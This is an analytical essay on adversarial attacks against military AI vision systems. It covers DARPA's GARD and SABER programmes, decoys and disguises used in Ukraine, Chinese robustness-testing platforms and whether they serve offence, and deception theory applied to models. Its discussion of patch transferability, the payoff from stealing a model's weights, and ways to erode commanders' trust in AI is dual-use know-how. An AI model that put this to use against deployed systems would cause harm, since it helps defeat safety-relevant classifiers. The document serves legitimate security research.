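Some defences work outdoors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed a printed patch in 540 frames. Two defences, LGS and NAPGuard, effectively removed it. A third, PAD, had done well in digital tests but often mistook people for patches in these photographs. Even without a defence, the attack weakened with distance and in brighter light. The detector's score rose from 60% at the closest camera position to 85% at nine metres.

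Other remedies backfire. Zhang and colleagues tried dividing the training data among three spare models, so that a defender could switch to another if an enemy stole one. Each model had less data to learn from, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 18% to 10–12%.

DARPA's first large effort was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). DARPA's *GARD* page says that defences tend to stop only particular attacks and that the programme aimed to find broader ones. GARD produced public tools, including a testbed called Armory and APRICOT, a dataset for testing patches in real settings. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that GARD was winding down that year and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. It also says the Pentagon had asked for $10 million for the programme's last year. Matt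 Turek, a DARPA official, called GARD's defences state of the art but gave no figures for how well they protect any military system.

The successor, SABER, is a 24-month programme that attacks complete systems. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), it does so because researchers in most earlier demonstrations controlled the data and could see inside the model. A red team, which plays the enemy, will combine physical tricks, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and an autonomous drone for reconnaissance or strike missions.

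Bastian, who manages the programme, scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalized scale, and the weights θ add up to one. If the vehicle slows from 20 km/h to 10, P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights, R is 2.5. A devastating attack that takes months and a fortune to prepare can therefore score worse than a crude, cheap one, which builds RAND's main objection into the measure. The red team is supposed to raise R by 40% over its own baseline within nine months.

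The plan also addresses two of the conditions for a field attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about its targets. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract.

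DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results from these exercises. On its *SABER* page, it still describes adversarial attacks as not "practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA has reason to stress this gap because it is funding work to fill it. It is also well placed to know of a counterexample, though it could hardly disclose a classified one on a public page.

### Evidence from war

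Most of the public evidence from real operations comes from Russia's war in Ukraine and concerns simple visual tricks. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* called the tactic's effectiveness unknown. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Moore's remarks show that American officials took the idea seriously, but Moore gave no count of missiles that missed. A seeker that compares its view with a stored picture may not use a trained model, so the tyres could be ordinary camouflage against older software.

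By June 2026, Russian crews were painting zebra stripes on military trucks to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted Hornet drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), the onboard software flags a target, which the operator can confirm or change before the drone attacks. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, calls the attack "choose-and-forget" because the drone flies the last stretch by itself. The stripes could therefore work by keeping the software from flagging the truck, or by breaking its lock on the truck after the operator has chosen it.

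Breaking the lock may be the harder of the two. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision that stores an image of the chosen target and follows it as it moves. If the Hornet works this way, its software would store the stripes as part of the truck's image, and their strong contrast might make the truck easier to follow. None of these reports shows that the Russians designed the stripes against a particular model, or compares the losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads.

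Physical attacks on computing power have a clearer record. *AI Warfare*, by Wang and colleagues, mentions Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 but doesn't report whether those centres ran any military AI. Such strikes avoid all the difficulties that RAND describes, because the attacker needs to know where the building is but nothing about the models inside.

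## Whether offensive aims shape what robustness platforms measure

Most attacks on a model depend on knowing how it fails. Several Chinese universities give away software, known as robustness platforms, that runs a set of attacks against models and scores the results. The developers present these platforms as safety tools, but some of the universities also do defence research, which raises the suspicion that their platforms measure what an attacker wants to know. This suspicion is hard to test because checking a defence also requires attacking it.

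### Who built the platforms

Beihang University's platform is AISafety, or Chongming (重明) in Chinese. In AISafety's introduction, the developers list public security, finance and national defence as fields in which AI has spread. They say they aim to find hidden defects in algorithms, make decisions easier to explain and protect models. They planned demonstrations in image classification, sentiment analysis of text and speech recognition. National defence appears only in the opening list, which is weak evidence of a military purpose because researchers often open by naming important users.

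*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describes the framework behind the platform. The framework combines 15 adversarial attacks, 19 kinds of ordinary corruption such as snow and blur, ten defences and 23 measures. Most of the authors worked at Beihang, one of them in its Institute of Unmanned System. Others came from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Zhongguancun Laboratory and the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation. The authors mention no military customers, though an institute for unmanned systems may well have some. Their example applications are self-driving cars, automatic checkouts and interactive robots.

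The Beihang team has since added more attacks and models. It says that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has built Chongming into its own service for testing algorithms, that it has tested software from 15 leading AI companies, and that a national programme for new-generation AI supports the work. These are civilian uses, although the ministry also oversees the defence industry.

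*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), from the same Beihang group, compared 49 standard network designs and more than 1,200 generated by software to see which designs and training methods make a model robust. Its co-authors included researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and JD, and at Berkeley, Johns Hopkins and Oxford. Foreign co-authors don't rule out a military use, but it would be odd for them to join a project meant to attack their own countries' models.

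In *CANARY*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the Beijing Institute of Technology describe their platform, which scores attacks as well as models. They tested 15 models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, with 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks. They say they want to let researchers evaluate models, attacks and defences quickly and fairly. On *Canary SEFI*, the software's download page, the developers add that they are looking for the best defence.

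Foreign analysts often count Beijing Institute of Technology and Beihang among the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with long ties to the arms industry. In its 2014 rules, an intelligent control laboratory at Beijing Institute of Technology told its researchers to choose research directions that suit national defence and the economy. SEM-Beihang's *MoE Key Laboratory of Complex System Analysis and Management Decision* (2016) lists "defense construction" among the purposes of a management laboratory at Beihang. Neither laboratory built a robustness platform. The two documents show that defence work is normal at these universities, but not who wanted AISafety or Canary, or why.

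*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), from Tsinghua University, is a more civilian comparison. It tested 16 models, most of them with some defence, against 15 attacks. One author worked at the company RealAI, and the paper gives self-driving cars, healthcare and finance as reasons for the work. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 study of American defence research also had Tsinghua co-authors, and an arm of the Central Military Commission paid for that study.

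The four projects score much the same things.

| Measure | AISafety | RobustART | Canary | Tsinghua (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, or accuracy under attack | White-box and black-box | Each attack, and the worst case | Combined into one score | Plotted as curves |
| Size of change | Three measures of visibility | Three fixed limits | Visibility counts as a cost | Plotted over a range of limits |
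| Transferability | From one substitute model | Between many pairs of models | Scored separately | From one substitute at a time |
| Number of queries | No separate score | No separate score | Scores computing cost | Up to 20,000 |
| Natural noise | 19 kinds of corruption | Four image sets, plus differences in image processing | None listed | None |

Tsinghua researchers later filled the gap in the last row. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), they criticized existing benchmarks for rarely testing adversarial examples and natural changes together, and built one that tests both.

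### What an attacker and a defender learn

Attack success and accuracy under attack measure nearly the same thing, one by counting a model's wrong answers and the other by counting its right ones. Guo and colleagues even confuse the two. Their formula for white-box "adversarial accuracy" counts wrong answers, but their table lists right ones. On the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, cut an undefended network's accuracy from 89.4% to zero. The best of their hardened networks fell only from 79.9% to 50.3%. On the larger pictures of ImageNet, none of the defences they tested kept accuracy above 1.5%. A defender can conclude from these results that hardening works on small pictures but hardly at all on larger ones, while an attacker can conclude that a hardened model may still be worth attacking.

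AISafety also records how confident the model is in its wrong answers. High confidence helps an attacker because the model is then less likely to pass a picture to a human for checking. A defender can use the same figure to decide whether a confidence threshold would catch the attack. Guo and colleagues found that some hardened models were confidently wrong, so a threshold would have been little help.

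A success rate means little without the size of the change that produced it. In Guo and colleagues' tests, one black-box method, the Boundary attack, reduced every CIFAR-10 model to 0.0% accuracy, including the one that had kept 50.3% under AutoAttack. The Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed limit, which probably explains the zeros. The size of that change matters to an attacker because larger changes are easier to notice, and to a defender because it shows how much interference the model tolerates before it fails.

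Dong and colleagues therefore plot accuracy across a range of limits. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the training method TRADES was more accurate than another method, PGD-AT, at a limit of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, so a defender choosing between them has to guess which limit the attacker will use.

Canary instead raises the limit until the attack stops improving, then lowers it as far as possible without losing much of the effect. This is meant to be fair, so that a badly chosen limit doesn't make a good attack look weak. The resulting setting is also the one that someone planning to use the attack would want.

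Dong and colleagues' results for one undefended network show how much an attacker gains from access to it. The network labelled 92.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero when the attacker had its weights, and also when the attacker could only submit images and see the scores it returned. When the researchers instead developed the alterations on a substitute model, the network still labelled 70.3% correctly. An attacker can use these figures to decide whether stealing a model, or gaining access to it, is worth the effort. A defender can use them to judge how much protection secrecy provides, and an online service can use them to decide when to cut off a suspicious customer.

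Transferability matters more to an army than the number of queries, which is mostly a civilian concern. In RobustART, Tang and colleagues sorted most of their networks into three groups by design: ordinary convolutional networks, lightweight ones, and newer types such as vision transformers. Attacks usually transferred better within a group than between groups. An attacker who knows only the general type of the enemy's network can therefore choose a better substitute, while a defender might combine types so that one attack is less likely to work on all of them.

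Tang and colleagues classify adversarial changes as rare in practice and natural noise as common. A defender who prepares only for adversarial changes may make the model worse. Training ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on adversarial examples cut its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.3% to 57.8%. In convolutional networks, this training also weakened resistance to corruption such as fog and blur. An attacker who sees that result may decide to make smoke instead of designing an adversarial pattern, which fits RAND's finding that cheap interference often works.

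Some of AISafety's measures are useful almost entirely to defenders, because they describe the side effects of a defence, which are of little use to an attacker. They compare a model before and after someone adds a defence, showing how much accuracy it loses on ordinary pictures and which pictures it newly gets right or wrong.

### The same numbers, read in two directions

Suppose a platform tests two models against three attacks and reports the accuracy that each model keeps. The numbers are invented.

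| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 55% | 10% | 41.7% | 10% |
| Model B | 40% | 38% | 35% | 37.7% | 35% |

A defender reads across the rows. Model A scores four points higher on average, but model B has the better worst case, at 35% against 10%. The choice between them depends on how often the enemy uses attack 3. If the enemy uses it in a share p of attempts and splits the rest evenly between the other two attacks, A scores 57.5(1 − p) + 10p and B scores 39(1 − p) + 35p. These are equal when p is about 0.43, and B is the better choice if the defender expects a higher share. An enemy who knows the table would use attack 3 every time.

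An attacker can read down the columns and see that attack 3 is best against both models. It makes A fail on 90% of pictures and B on 65%, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model the enemy uses. The table can also help spies decide which model's weights to steal. If only attack 3 requires the weights, stealing A's would let the attacker lower A's accuracy by 45 points more than attack 2 does, while stealing B's would lower B's by only three more.

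RobustART's worst-case score is stricter than the last column because it counts a picture as safe only if every attack on it fails. Model B keeps at least 35% under each of the three attacks, but the table doesn't show whether they succeed on the same pictures. B's worst-case score could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 35%, and A's anywhere from 0 to 10%. A defender whose enemy can try several patterns needs the worst-case score, which the platform can calculate only from the results for each picture.

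Canary compresses such results further with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a candidate's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. The method assumes that one underlying trait explains all the results, which Tang and colleagues' findings make doubtful. Vision transformers were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under a simpler attack. One transformer design was more robust than a convolutional model at the smallest limit but less robust when the limit was four times larger. A single score hides these reversals, which both attackers and defenders would want to see.

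### Grounds for suspicion

The contents of the platforms' libraries are the first evidence of offensive influence. AISafety launched with 15 adversarial attacks and ten defences. According to *CANARY*, the platform's ready-made library holds 30 attacks and ten defences, and its attack module computes 17 measures, compared with three for a model's ordinary performance. Sun and colleagues also treat the ranking of attacks as a result in its own right. Someone compiling the "vulnerability library" that Zhao Xiangang proposed in the PLA Daily could use a database of which attacks defeat which models.

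Guo and colleagues come closest to acknowledging an offensive use. They write that their measures can also help researchers design attacks, because a measure that shows what makes a model robust shows what to impair. They likewise advise people designing defences to strengthen whatever the measure captures.

Numbda's *AI-Testing*, a code page for Chongming, describes Chongming as a library for studying the whole process of adversarial attack and evaluation. Its worked example runs a one-step attack on a small network and reports how much the attack changed the images. A beginner who follows the example learns to make adversarial examples before learning anything about defending against them.

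*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026), a later study from the Beijing Institute of Technology published in the institute's own journal, explicitly links attack and evaluation. It presents patches that make a detector miss aircraft or report ones that aren't there. The reported success rate averaged 78.86% against versions of YOLOv8, a popular public detector. Patches made for one version still worked on others more than 65% of the time on average. The researchers wrote "from an attacker's perspective" and offered the results as a reference for people who build robustness tests.

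The researchers say they are concerned with the safety of drone inspections and air deliveries, but their pictures came from MAR20, a collection of overhead images of military aircraft. This mismatch is the most suspicious detail in any of these papers, because a delivery company doesn't need to know how to hide military aircraft from satellites. However, MAR20 is public and contains many labelled aircraft, so the researchers may have used it because it was available. "Defense" in the English title also sounds more military than the original Chinese term, 安防, which means security and protection and covers burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

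Even if the study had a military purpose, it couldn't have influenced the design of AISafety, RobustART or Canary, which appeared between 2021 and 2023. It is also a weak technical test of the claim. YOLOv8's versions differ mainly in size and share a basic design, so success across them doesn't show that the patches would fool an unfamiliar detector. The researchers emphasize a comparison with random noise, which an adversarial patch should beat easily.

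The platforms don't come with military images. AISafety's guide to its data sets lists CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and explains how users can add their own. Canary's models were trained on the same two data sets and one related to CIFAR-10. A military laboratory could load photographs of American tanks into either platform, as it could with any Western toolkit. Military images do appear in attack papers such as the aircraft study, where they are evidence about the researchers who wrote those papers.

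PLA researchers read this literature. In 2022, Li Zituo, Sun Jianbin and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology published a review of ways to evaluate adversarial robustness in image classification. The civilian National Natural Science Foundation and Hunan province funded the work. A military university has a defensive reason to be interested, because the PLA has to test its own models and Chinese officers complain that it tests them badly.

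### The same measures outside China

Western researchers measure robustness in much the same way. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks more than 120 models and tests them against AutoAttack and common corruptions. Its lead authors worked in Germany, Switzerland and the United States. RobustART's developers built their software with two Western toolkits, Foolbox and ART. The field already shared these measures, so a Chinese military sponsor isn't needed to explain them.

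The ratio of attacks to models doesn't divide along national lines either. Sun and colleagues used Canary to test 24 attacks on 15 models, while RobustBench uses a bundle of four attacks on more than 120, so Canary seems to focus on attacks and RobustBench on models. RobustART, from a university with defence ties, is much closer to RobustBench, with nine attacks on more than 1,200 networks. AISafety and RobustART come from the same Beihang group but emphasise different things, probably because they were designed to answer different questions.

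Defenders also have good reason to collect attacks, because testing with only weak ones can make a model look much safer than it is. Dong and colleagues recall defensive distillation, which seemed to make models robust until researchers attacked it properly. They found a similar problem with a defence that adds random noise. One attack that sends trial pictures to the defended model left it at 79.7% accuracy, while a better one reduced it to 48.6%. This is a reason to include strong attacks, though it doesn't explain why a platform needs 30 of them.

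The academic reward for new attacks probably explains much of the rest. Dong Yinpeng's 2021 thesis at Tsinghua has four main contributions:

- a pair of methods for making attacks transfer better;
- an attack on face recognition that needs only the model's final answers;
- a training method that hardens models;
- the Tsinghua benchmark.

Dong also tested the face-recognition attack on a commercial system. All of this work fits the stated aim of finding weaknesses so that others can build better models. The benchmark paper similarly mixes attack and defence, and in it Dong and colleagues suggest future research on stronger attacks against randomised defences.

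General journals keep publishing research on adversarial attacks. In 2026, Yan Qinglong and colleagues described a patch in a leading Chinese automation journal that transfers between detectors, and they tested it on real objects. Shu, Tu and Liu (2026) published an attack in a computing journal and justified it by the limited success rate and transferability of earlier methods. A young researcher can get a degree by improving either measure, so platforms that report them would attract users even without military demand.

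Similar measures are also used in the West, so they are poor evidence of offensive influence, though they don't rule it out. Suppose 90% of platforms built for attackers have attack-heavy libraries, as do 80% of those built for ordinary academic reasons. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that a platform was built for attackers should raise that to only 22% on seeing such a library. These figures are illustrative, but the real rates would have to be much further apart for an attack-heavy library to be strong evidence.

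Some of the developers' choices would be strange in a tool for attackers. Guo and colleagues advise against relying on transferred attacks to judge robustness. In their ImageNet test, an attack with full knowledge of an undefended network cut its accuracy from 82.3% to zero, while one they had made against a different network left it at 70.6%. A defender can ignore the second result because it makes the model look safer than it is, but it is the result that matters to an army that has never seen the enemy's model.

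The emphasis on invisibility is also wrong for most battlefield attacks. AISafety has three measures of how visible a change is, including one that gives more weight to changes in smooth areas of a picture, where people notice them more easily. An army painting a truck might want to avoid alerting a human analyst, but it would care more about distance, viewing angle, weather and cost.

Chinese researchers complain that the tests are unrealistic. In *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望*, Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao and colleagues (2026) review research on AI resilience, which they define as the ability to withstand disturbances, resist attack, recover and improve. They found that measures such as accuracy and attack success rate suit only the laboratory and usually cover one aspect of resilience at a time. They want tests of whole systems facing several problems at once, such as an attack combined with a hardware failure,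 and they want to measure the overhead of defending a model and the time it takes to recover. They suggest finance, medicine, transport and industrial control as settings for these tests.

The public platforms probably lack more realistic tests because simpler ones are more convenient, though this is only an inference. Any student with a graphics card can download ImageNet and calculate a success rate, while a test with real cameras and vehicles costs money and takes months. If military planners had been steering the platforms towards offence for five years, they would probably have added more realistic tests.

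An attacker could still use a platform's results, even if nobody designed the platform for offence. The evidence that these platforms are useful for offence is much stronger than the evidence that they were designed for it. The PLA could also fund a group because its existing measures suit an offensive programme, in which case the measures would look the same before and after the funding.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

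Certified guarantees would be a good sign of defensive intent. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given picture. It helps a defender directly, but an attacker learns little from it except which pictures to avoid. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, by Wang, Ai and colleagues at Beihang (2026), covers verification and certification alongside tests with random corruption. The survey isn't by the AISafety team, but it shows that a university with defence ties also supports work of little use to attackers.

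If a platform lacked certificates, the reason would be harder to interpret, because certificates lower accuracy. Tsinghua's benchmark includes two models with certified defences. One labels 66.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 92.6% for an undefended network, and the other labels 52.4% correctly on ImageNet, against 78.0%. The networks also differ in other ways, so the defence may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a researcher could leave certificates out simply because few people would use such models.

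Tests with several sensors, or tests that score the outcome of a mission, would show that a platform's designers had real operations in mind, but not whether they meant to attack or defend. DARPA's SABER programme, which DARPA describes as defensive, attacks complete vehicles and drones and scores the time and cost of each attack, so Canary's measures of attack cost aren't evidence of an offensive aim.

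The systems a platform tests are better evidence of its purpose than the measures it uses. Engineers who want to protect Chinese systems will test those systems, while engineers who want to defeat American drones will try to copy the drones' models and cameras. An attacker would also want to know whether an adversarial pattern still works after the enemy retrains its models, and whether soldiers can produce it cheaply in the field. The public platforms mostly test standard networks that engineers everywhere use, which is consistent with defense, offense and ordinary academic work.

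The platforms' publication is weak evidence that they were built for defence or out of academic ambition, since a military programme would have reason to keep its best attacks secret. But the PLA may have private versions with different attacks, targets and scores. If so, the open versions would be a poor guide to what the private ones measure.

The most direct evidence would be a record of who requested which measures, such as a contract requiring Beihang or the Beijing Institute of Technology to score attacks on foreign equipment. It would also be strong evidence if a platform added such scores soon after a defence sponsor began funding it, and dropped measures like the accuracy a model loses when it is protected against attacks. Outsiders could at least check for these changes, because the code is public. They could compare old and new versions of AISafety and Canary and match the changes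 to the dates of grants.

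## How deceiving a machine differs from deceiving a commander

Theorists of military deception have mostly written about misleading people. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, an influential study for the CIA, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) at the US Naval Postgraduate School define deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. The deceiver wants to shape what the target believes, change what the target does as a result, and benefit from that change. The researchers complain that people often call a deception successful when it has only changed a belief.

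By that standard, making a model mislabel a picture is only the first step in a deception. Daniel and colleagues describe a process in which people collect information about an enemy, analysts interpret it, and gatekeepers choose what to pass to the leaders who act on it. A recognition model takes over some of the interpreting and sorting, but usually not the decision. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) summarizes American doctrine, which treats enemy sensors as a way to reach the decision maker and not normally as the target. A wrong label helps the attacker only if a commander or an autonomous weapon then makes a mistake that benefits the attacker, including a failure to act.

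### Confusion and false certainty

Daniel and colleagues distinguish deception that increases ambiguity (A-type) from deception that leads the enemy to one false belief (M-type). Plan Bodyguard, which supported the Normandy landings, was largely A-type. The Allies threatened invasions from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them more in France. Germany's deception of Stalin in 1941 was M-type, because it convinced him that the build-up on his border was an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain.

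The two types of deception often blend. Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude South, the Allied operation that pointed to a landing at Calais, only about three-quarters of the way towards pure misdirection, because Hitler and most of his generals still considered other landing sites.

The distinction between A-type and M-type deception is not the same as the one between untargeted attacks, which are meant to produce any wrong answer, and targeted attacks, which are meant to produce a chosen one. To see why, suppose a model classifies a missile launcher by giving each of three labels a probability. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures the model's uncertainty. It is zero when one label has all the probability and 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely.

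| | Launcher (correct) | Truck | Bus | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.57 bits |
| Blurring attack | 36% | 33% | 31% | 1.58 bits |
| Mislabelling attack | 2% | 95% | 3% | 0.33 bits |

The technical terms "targeted" and "untargeted" describe whether the attacker chose the wrong answer, not how sure the victim ends up, which is what the military terms "A-type" and "M-type" describe. A researcher would count the blurring attack as a failure because "launcher" still has the highest score, but it is a good A-type deception if the staff sees the low score and waits for another picture. The mislabelling attack succeeds as an untargeted attack, and also as a targeted one if the attacker wanted "truck". It is closer to M-type because it leaves the model more certain than before.

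An attack can also affect headquarters differently from the model. If a pattern makes the model confidently report a truck in one picture and a bus in the next, the conflicting reports add to the staff's confusion. An untargeted attack could therefore cause delay, paralysis and scattered forces, which a US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists lists as the expected results of A-type deception.

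### What the deceiver needs to know

Good deceivers of people know what their victims already expect. Stalin expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before attacking, so he could explain away the German troops as long as no ultimatum had come. Ryan and Singer reproduce ten maxims from a 1981 CIA project, and the first is that maintaining an existing belief is usually easier than changing it.

Deceiving a model takes more technical intelligence and less insight into character than deceiving a commander. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a hypothetical model that has learned to recognise destroyers and aircraft carriers by their grey hulls. Repainting a destroyer might then make the model classify it as a container ship. An engineer with a copy of the model could find this weakness by trying thousands of colours, but studying the opposing admiral's career would not reveal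 it. Without a copy, the navy would have to test colours on its own approximation of the model. Deceptions aimed at a commander such as Stalin could not be tested on a copy of him at all.

Some deceptions need much less knowledge. Tangredi (2021), in *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, suggests logging in to a shopping site and clicking on tennis rackets. The site's marketing software will soon treat the visitor as a tennis player, even if the visitor has never held a racket. The visitor only has to know what the software records and what it predicts. If an enemy's software predicts landings from traffic, a military equivalent might be sending supply trucks repeatedly to an empty port. The deceiver would still need enough insight into people to know what the enemy's staff does with the prediction.

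Identical copies of a model make a successful deception more valuable. If a disguise fools any one analyst 30% of the time, independently, it fools all five analysts in a cell only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Five copies of one model give the same answer when they look at the same picture, so a disguise that fools one copy 30% of the time fools all five 30% of the time. Different viewing angles would restore some variety, but not the disagreement that comes from different training and experience. Stalin had to threaten an agent who correctly predicted the German attack to keep the warning from spreading, but identical copies of a model would not produce such a dissenter.

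### Plausibility and feedback

Daniel and colleagues think a deception's plausibility predicts its success better than its secrecy does. An Allied deception planner wrote in 1944 that an enemy reacts only to information that a second source confirms. People can also be too suspicious. In a survey of ten apparent intelligence windfalls, five genuine and five planted, the recipients accepted every plant and dismissed four of the genuine ones as too good to be true.

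A deception aimed at software doesn't have to look plausible to a person. Rand Waltzman, a former DARPA programme manager, gives a fictional example in *Defense Dossier*, a collection by Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues (2024). Small drones emit radar signals that imitate incoming missiles, a machine-learning defence system uses up its interceptors on them, and a real missile gets through. Anyone watching the drones through a camera would know they weren't missiles, but the deception works if nobody looks in time.

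A deception again has to be plausible when a person checks the software's result, which is more likely to happen with decoys than with disguises. Pikner (2021), in *Leveraging Multi-Domain Military Deception to Expose the Enemy in 2035*, separates false positives, where the enemy detects something that isn't there, from false negatives, where it misses something that is. A false positive raises an alert, so an officer may examine the picture, and the decoy then has to fool both the software and the officer. A false negative raises no alert, so a person may never see the pattern that hides a ship from the software. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, people will spend their time checking what the software reports instead of looking through the original images.

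A deceiver also needs to know whether the deception is still working. Daniel and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the deceiver watches the target's behaviour and adjusts the story. People can hold false beliefs for a long time. In the same study, Richards Heuer argues that victims tend to favour their first hypothesis even after being warned about deception. After D-Day, strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks.

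Retraining a model may remove the mistake that a deceiver relies on, and the deceiver may see no sign of the change. A crew that had painted its truck with a pattern to fool the model would probably learn that the pattern had stopped working only when a missile struck. Suppose the enemy retrains every month, and each round has a 20% chance of removing the fault. A pattern that worked in January then has only a 26% chance of still working after six rounds (0.8⁶).

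The defender could also keep the discovery secret. Daniel and colleagues warn that a target who recognises a deception can send false signals back through the deceiver's feedback channels. If an army painted its most valuable launchers with a pattern that the enemy had learned to recognise, the pattern would show the enemy which vehicles to hit. The enemy could ignore a few painted launchers at first so that the army kept painting more.

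### The exercise at Zhurihe

In the exercise at Zhurihe, decoy guns and imitation signatures helped the Red side destroy more than half of the Blue side's firing units. The deception gave Blue a false belief, and Blue acted on it in a way that benefited Red. According to Graham and Singer in Defense One, Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real artillery. Blue fired on them at night, and target after target appeared to be destroyed, but the firing showed Red where Blue's own guns were. Blue had only begun moving to avoid return fire when the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed its losses.

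Graham and Singer published this account in November 2025 but didn't date the exercise or name a Chinese report of it, and no matching report is easy to find in Chinese. The date would help show what kind of AI Blue might have had, because the PLA has held large exercises against simulated enemies for years, including the Stride series that *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises* (Logan, 2017) describes. The account also leaves out how many decoys Red used, whether an officer approved each target, and what the software contributed.

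Ordinary decoys could explain the whole result. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* reports that a brigade of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division had similar success using inflatable guns and false radio signals to lure its opponents into attacking and giving away their positions. Pikner, a US Army officer, had already proposed using phantom formations to make an enemy switch on its sensors and fire its missiles, so that American forces could find and destroy them. Both traps work because firing a gun or switching on a radar is easy to detect, and neither requires a flaw in an AI model.

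The software at Zhurihe may still have mattered, because if it shortened the time between detecting a target and firing, Blue's officers had less time to notice that something was wrong. Running the exercise again with the same decoys and Blue's software switched off would show how much difference it made.

Red's officers may also have known far more about Blue's AI than they would about an American system in a war. According to *從朱日和跨越系列軍演淺談合成旅(營)作戰指揮與戰術運用* (葛祐成, 2018), an article in a Taiwanese army journal, Zhurihe has its own professional opposing force, the 195th mechanized infantry brigade. If that brigade played Blue, the AI was presumably Chinese.

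### The "deception gap"

Graham and Singer say the PLA's work adds to fears of a "deception gap", in which the United States and its partners fall behind because they fail to master the new tools. Singer and Mick Ryan, a retired major general, had used the phrase that May for a difference in habits, arguing that China and Russia put deception at the centre of military activity at every level, while Western armed forces integrate it less fully. The study, published by New America, concludes that culture and technology together have very likely opened a gap between authoritarian and democratic armed forces.

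The difference in doctrine is plausible, but culture is a weak explanation for it. In 1980, Daniel and colleagues found the idea of national "deception styles" suggestive but undeveloped. Some of the best recent examples in Ryan and Singer's study come from Ukraine, a democracy. Before a robotic assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers that played soldiers' voices behind Russian lines. Before the Kursk offensive that year, Ukraine encouraged the belief that it couldn't attack on a large scale. Ryan and Singer also single out American doctrine for its clear principles of deception. A gap in practice might still exist, but showing it would require comparable figures for both sides, such as how often units train against decoys and how many they identify.

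### Making commanders distrust sound software

An attacker can also target the commander's confidence in the model. In Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, US Army officers Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas propose flooding enemy AI with false signals and confronting it with situations unlike those in its training data, to make it ineffective and break the staff's trust in it. Pikner sees a further danger that a staff relying on software for years may lose the skill to work without it, then stop trusting the software just when it is most needed.

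An attack can do more harm by destroying the staff's trust in the software than by causing errors. Suppose targeting software identifies 95 contacts in 100 correctly, while the staff working alone identifies 75. An attack that spoils five more answers leaves the software at 90, still well above the staff. If the failures frighten the staff into switching the software off, the number of correct answers falls by 20 instead of five. The attacker might get the same result with a few public failures or a convincing rumour of a backdoor. The best protection is to know how often the software is right under attack, because the staff in this example should keep using it until its accuracy falls below 75%.

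Making an enemy distrust its AI conflicts with using that AI to mislead it. An army that has secretly found a way to make enemy software report launchers in the wrong valley needs the enemy commander to keep trusting the software. Using the trick repeatedly, or boasting about it, would destroy that trust. Distrust is probably more useful to an attacker who wants to delay the enemy, or whose trick will soon stop working anyway.

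### Whether AI makes armies easier to deceive

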